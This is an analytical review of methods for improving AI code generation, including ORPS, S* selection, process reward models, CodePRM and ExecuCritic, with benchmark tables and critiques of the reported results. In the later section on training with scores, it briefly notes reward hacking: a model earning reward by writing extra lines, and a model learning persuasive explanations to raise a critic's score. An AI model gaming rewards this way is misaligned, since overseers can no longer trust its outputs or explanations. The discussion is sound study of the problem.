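ORPS scored an average of 17.9 points higher with benchmark tests than with self-generated tests. That increase is twice the gain ORPS made over CoT when it used self-generated tests. Some of the increase comes from using the grading tests during the search, but Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their generated tests may be relatively weak. The losses on MBPP suggest that weak tests sometimes make the results worse.

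A test can be weak because its input doesn't expose the bug or because its expected output is wrong. The second fault is hard to avoid, since predicting the right output can be almost as difficult as solving the problem. S∗ avoids it by generating inputs without expected outputs. It first generates 16 programs and repairs each for up to two rounds, using the public tests. It then runs the programs on generated inputs and groups those that behave alike. For each pair of groups, the model writes inputs intended to make two programs produce different outputs, S∗ runs both programs, and the model judges which did better. S∗ then selects a program from the group with the most wins as its answer.

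In the subset problem, a correct program would return 2 for [6, 10, 15] and a faulty one would return 1. The model would only have to choose between those two answers, which is easier than producing the right one unaided. Choosing between answers can't help if every candidate program makes the same mistake, as the three in the earlier example did.

S∗ raised Qwen 7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 29.4% to 54.4% when GPT-4o mini selected the final program, and to 52.8% when Qwen 7B selected it. Majority voting reached 40.5%. S∗ also improved reasoning models, raising o1-mini from 76.5% to 85.3%. The main ORPS experiments did not include reasoning models.

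These gains combine drawing many programs, repairing them and choosing among them. Li and colleagues tested the choice separately with four models on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, starting from eight programs per problem:

| Way of choosing the final program | Mean Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Public tests only | 53.8% |
| Public tests, then generated tests with expected outputs | 55.3% |
| Public tests, then a model's judgement without running more code | 55.7% |
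| Public tests, then S∗ selection | 57.5% |

Ordinary generated tests helped a little, with the four models' scores averaging 55.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that these tests bring no improvement, based on a printed average of 53.1% that doesn't match those scores. S∗ selection did better for all four models, by 0.5 to 3.8 points, but Li and colleagues ran the experiments only once.

Better selection can help only when at least one candidate program is correct. In the February 2025 preprint, Li and colleagues calculated what perfect selection would achieve on CodeContests. It would have raised Qwen 7B's score only from 10.9% to 12.1%, so that model's main difficulty was writing a correct program at all. The 32B model's score would have risen from 21.8% to 29.7%, so better tests could help it more.

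The 12.1% is also well below the 20.6% that ORPS reached on CodeContests with the same 7B model. ORPS may produce correct programs more often because it revises over more rounds. But its settings allow at most 15 tests per problem. If that limit also applied to grading, ORPS was graded much more leniently than S∗, whose programs had to pass roughly 200 private tests.

Another approach is to train a model to write better tests. Bruches and colleagues describe UTGen, which trains a model to produce inputs and expected outputs that reveal faults in code, and UTRL, which trains a test writer and a code writer against each other. A 3B model trained with UTRL wrote better tests than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. ORPS could use such a model without changing its search, but it would then depend on a trained component.

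## Whether code generation needs a trained reward model

Yu and colleagues present ORPS's ability to work without training as one of its main advantages. They argue that training a process reward model (PRM) grounds a model's judgement in human-defined criteria, and that test results can provide similar grounding without that training. In their view, language models can already reflect on their own work and need only execution results to "activate this ability", so training a reward model may waste data and time.

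This argument fits mathematics better than code. OpenAI's PRM for mathematics learned from human labels, but PRMs for code usually learn from labels produced by running tests, as in the ByteDance work of Dai and colleagues, so their training is also grounded in execution. The practical choice is whether a scorer should be trained on past test results, be given the current ones, or both.

### Trained and untrained scorers on LBPP

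Yu and colleagues tested their claim with Qwen 7B on LBPP. They varied whether the scorer was trained and whether it judged whole programs or separate lines of thought. To train a scorer, they fine-tuned Qwen 7B on a random half of LBPP, using filtered GPT-4 outputs in place of human labels. The table also includes the CoT baseline, which has no scorer.

| What the scorer judged | Trained? | Pass@1 | Programs that ran |
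|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programs (ORPS) | No | 59.9% | 92.6% |
| Whole programs | Yes | 37.0% | 65.4% |
| Lines of thought | No | 38.3% | 70.4% |
| Lines of thought | Yes | 32.1% | 59.3% |
| Nothing (CoT) | n/a | 40.1% | 72.2% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that judging whole programs works better than judging lines, and that an untrained scorer works better than a trained one. But both trained scorers did worse than no scorer at all, which suggests that these particular reward models were poor. That isn't surprising, given that they learned from only 81 problems.

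The scores also seem to come from different sets of problems. A score of 59.9% is possible on all 162 problems (97 solved) but not on the 81 left over after training. The other three scores match 30, 31 and 26 solved out of 81. If Yu and colleagues used the smaller set for those three, the scores differ by at most five problems, which could easily be due to chance. The ORPS critic's lead is too large to explain by chance.

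A better explanation for that lead is the information each scorer received. In the line-by-line versions, the model wrote several chains of thought, the scorer rated their steps, and the model then wrote a program from the best chain. The scorer had no test results to use because no program existed yet. The trained whole-program scorer is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues say that its implementation matched ORPS, which suggests that it received test results. But only 65.4% of its chosen programs ran, fewer than with CoT, and a scorer that made good use of test results should have rejected most programs that crashed.

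The ORPS critic also writes a critique before it gives a score, while a conventional PRM gives only a number. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of training from the effects of reading test results and writing out the reasoning.

### PRM-GPT and PRM-Human

For the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues built two stronger PRMs. They trained PRM-GPT on 13,644 labels generated by a GPT model, and PRM-Human on 836 steps labelled by people. The human annotators had an agreement score of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they evidently found it hard to judge whether a step towards a program was good.

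Yu and colleagues compared the methods at 20, 50 and 100 model calls per problem, and PRM-GPT did worse with more calls. More calls produce more candidates to choose from. Choosing at random would work about equally well with any number of candidates, so the decline suggests that PRM-GPT gave its highest ratings to bad candidates, which are more numerous in a larger pool. A more accurate PRM might not have this fault.

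On CodeContests, with 100 calls per problem, both PRMs also did worse than REx, which ranks programs by their test results alone:

| Method | Pass@1 | Programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| PRM-GPT | 4.9% | 17.3% |
| PRM-Human | 9.9% | 23.5% |
| REx | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| ORPS | 20.6% | 40.6% |

More than three-quarters of the programs chosen with either PRM failed to run at all. Running each candidate once would have exposed these failures, so the table is good evidence for executing code but weaker evidence against training a reward model. PRM-Human scored twice as high as PRM-GPT with about a sixteenth as many labels, which suggests that label quality matters a lot. The methods may not have been tested on the same problems, because the PRM percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 81 or 162, while the other percentages match whole numbers out of 165.

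### A trained PRM that reads test results

In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei made the missing comparison, between a trained and an untrained scorer that both see test results. They used tree search to collect chains of thought for 600 problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. They labelled each thought with the average share of private tests passed by the programs generated from it. For example, a thought that led to three programs passing 100%, 90% and 50% of the tests would be labelled 0.8. They then trained Qwen 7B to predict these labels from the problem, the thoughts, the finished program and its results on public tests.

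The findings support half of the ORPS argument. Test results made untrained models much better at scoring thoughts. A PRM trained conventionally, without the program or its results, chose among candidates no better than random scores did. This would explain why the line-by-line PRM trained by Yu and colleagues was so weak.

But CodePRM did better than untrained Qwen 7B and untrained GPT-4o mini when both were given the same test results. If models needed only execution results to judge well, training should not have helped. CodePRM also beat three publicly available PRMs that did not read test results. When choosing among 16 programs per problem written by GPT-4o mini, it picked a correct one for 54% of introductory problems, 52% of interview problems and 23% of competition problems. The best of the other PRMs reached 38%, 37% and 21%.

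The advantage of training was smaller when Li and colleagues used the scorer to find faulty thoughts for the model to rewrite. They tried two rules, rewriting only the lowest-scoring thought or rewriting every thought that scored below a threshold. The table gives the average share of private tests passed under the better rule for each scorer.

| Scorer | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
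| GPT-4o mini, untrained | 75.5% | 77.6% | 43.5% |
| CodePRM | 77.2% | 76.3% | 48.2% |

A capable general model did about as well as the specialised one except on the hardest problems, where it trailed by almost five points. Even that gap is uncertain, because each difficulty level had only 100 test problems. These results contradict the claim that training is useless, but they suggest that a stronger untrained critic can replace much of that training.

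### Judging whole answers

Another part of the ORPS argument has support from outside programming. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of trained reward model on multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law and health. The models scored either steps or whole answers, and either gave a number directly or wrote out their reasoning before a verdict. Among the models that gave only a number, those that scored steps did better in mathematics, as OpenAI had found, but the two kinds did about equally well across the 14 subjects. The most reliable model across those subjects wrote out its reasoning and then judged the whole answer.

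One reason is that errors in step scoring accumulate. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects a good step with probability $e$, independently each time, and a solution fails if any step does. A flawless solution with $T$ steps then survives with probability

$$(1-e)^T$$

With $e = 0.05$, a five-step solution survives 77% of the time and a twenty-step solution only 36%. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error of a step-based score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while their bound for whole-answer scores doesn't depend on length. Step scorers also tend to reject solutions that make a mistake and then correct it. In a mathematics test set, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer.

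Both findings support the design of the ORPS critic, which writes a critique and then scores a whole draft. ORPS is also meant to correct earlier mistakes, so a scorer that stopped at the first mistake would suit it badly. But all four kinds of reward model in this study were trained, and none could run code. The study therefore supports the critic's form but doesn't show that the critic can work without training.

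### Predicting test results before running the code

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) trained a critic for a different purpose. Before a finished program is run, the critic reads it, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether it will pass. They trained the critic together with the model that writes the code, using real test results as the critic's labels. The table gives average scores over six programming benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, a newer model than those in the ORPS experiments.

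| Method | Model that writes the code | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Untrained | 38.0% |
| Prompted reviewer | Untrained | 41.2% |
| Run every candidate and refine | Untrained | 44.3% |
| Single answer | Fine-tuned on examples | 40.1% |
| Ranking by trained critic | Fine-tuned on examples | 42.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from tests | Trained on test results | 44.9% |
| ExecuCritic | Trained on test results and critic scores | 48.3% |

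The trained critic scored 42.5%, and the prompted reviewer, which had no extra training for these tasks, scored 41.2%. But the critic worked with a better code-writing model. Compared with a single answer from the same model, the reviewer added 3.2 points, the trained critic 2.4, and running every candidate 6.3. These figures are consistent with Yu and colleagues' claim that execution helps more than a trained scorer when the code takes little compute to run. But if the tests that guided refinement also graded the answers, the 6.3-point gain has the same weakness as the ORPS scores with benchmark tests. Cao and He define execution feedback in terms of hidden tests and do not clearly separate the two uses.

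The trained critic was much better than the prompted reviewer at ranking patches for real software before running them, scoring 59.6 to 48.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality. CodePRM, by contrast, found that a PRM without test results was no better than chance. The results probably differ because the critic read a complete program, while the conventional PRM read only the thoughts behind one.

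### When scores train the model

In the ExecuCritic table, the model trained on critic scores as well as test results scored highest, 3.4 points above reinforcement learning from tests alone. ORPS uses its critic's scores only to rank drafts. If the critic overrates a bad program, the search may submit that program, but the error doesn't change the model. In reinforcement learning, the same error makes the model more likely to write similar programs later, and it can learn to exploit whatever the scorer overrates. Dai and colleagues saw a simple case of this when their model could earn reward by writing extra lines. However, the benefits of training carry over to later problems, while ORPS has to make hundreds of model calls again on every problem.

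Training also needs detailed scores. A common method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails its tests, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. Dai and colleagues wanted a PRM mainly for such cases.

Results from training with PRMs are positive but modest. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* describes an experiment with a 770-million-parameter model. A larger model rewrote correct programs one line at a time, changing either what the line did or only how it did it. A rewritten line got a positive label if the program still passed every test. A PRM trained on about 6,100 of these labels classified 76% of held-out examples correctly, and the researchers used its scores as rewards. They tested the resulting model on 100 problems from a version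 of MBPP with extra tests. Pass@80 is the share of problems for which at least one of 80 programs passes.

| Source of reward | Pass@1 | Pass@80 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 60.3% |
| Feedback from running the code (PPOCoder) | 18.5% | 61.9% |
| Reward model for whole programs | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| PRM | 18.7% | 63.8% |

The PRM helped most when the model had many attempts, but the whole-program reward model did better for a single attempt. Both differences are uncertain because there were only 100 problems. The published version of *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* also reports advantages for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs and needs no separate reward model during that training.

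ExecuCritic limits the damage from a bad critic by checking it against the tests on every problem. The training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is how far the attempt's test result lies above the group's average, $S_i$ is the same quantity for its critic score, and $\alpha$ is a fixed weight of 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between test results and critic scores across the group. If the critic tends to rate passing programs higher, $\rho$ is positive and its scores count. If they are unrelated to the results, $\rho$ is near zero and the critic has little effect. If it prefers failing programs, $\rho$ is negative and reverses its advice.

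The drawback of this safeguard is that the correlation is undefined when every attempt fails, because the test results do not vary. Setting it to zero would be the cautious choice, but would remove the critic's influence just when guidance is most needed. Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the code passes, has a similar limitation. Its reasoning reward can separate better from worse attempts when all of them pass, but not when all of them fail.

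Requiring programs to pass tests also can't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest. The ORPS critic reads the model's reasoning as well as its code, so using its scores as training rewards would also reward persuasive explanations. The model could learn to write explanations that raise its score, even if its programs still had to pass every test.

### When tests are expensive or missing

Reinforcement learning for code is currently close to the ORPS position on tests, but it still uses trained scorers. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. For writing programs from descriptions, it recommends test results as the main reward wherever tests exist. It recommends using process scores only to supplement sparse test results and, where possible, rewarding qualities such as good reasoning only in code that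 works.

Trained scorers are more useful for tasks where code is harder to test. A code-completion tool often produces a fragment that can't run on its own, and a security flaw may not show up in any available test. A fix for a reported bug in a large project can usually be tested, but each test run can be slow. Masud and colleagues describe several bug-fixing systems that use trained scorers to choose among patches, alongside tests or in place of some of them.

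On repository tasks, ExecuCritic used 10.7 test runs per solved problem, compared with 24.0 for running every candidate. ORPS runs every draft, which is reasonable for short functions. But a full ORPS search produces 260 drafts. If each run took 120 seconds, the limit Cao and He set for repository tasks, testing them one after another would take almost nine hours for a single bug.
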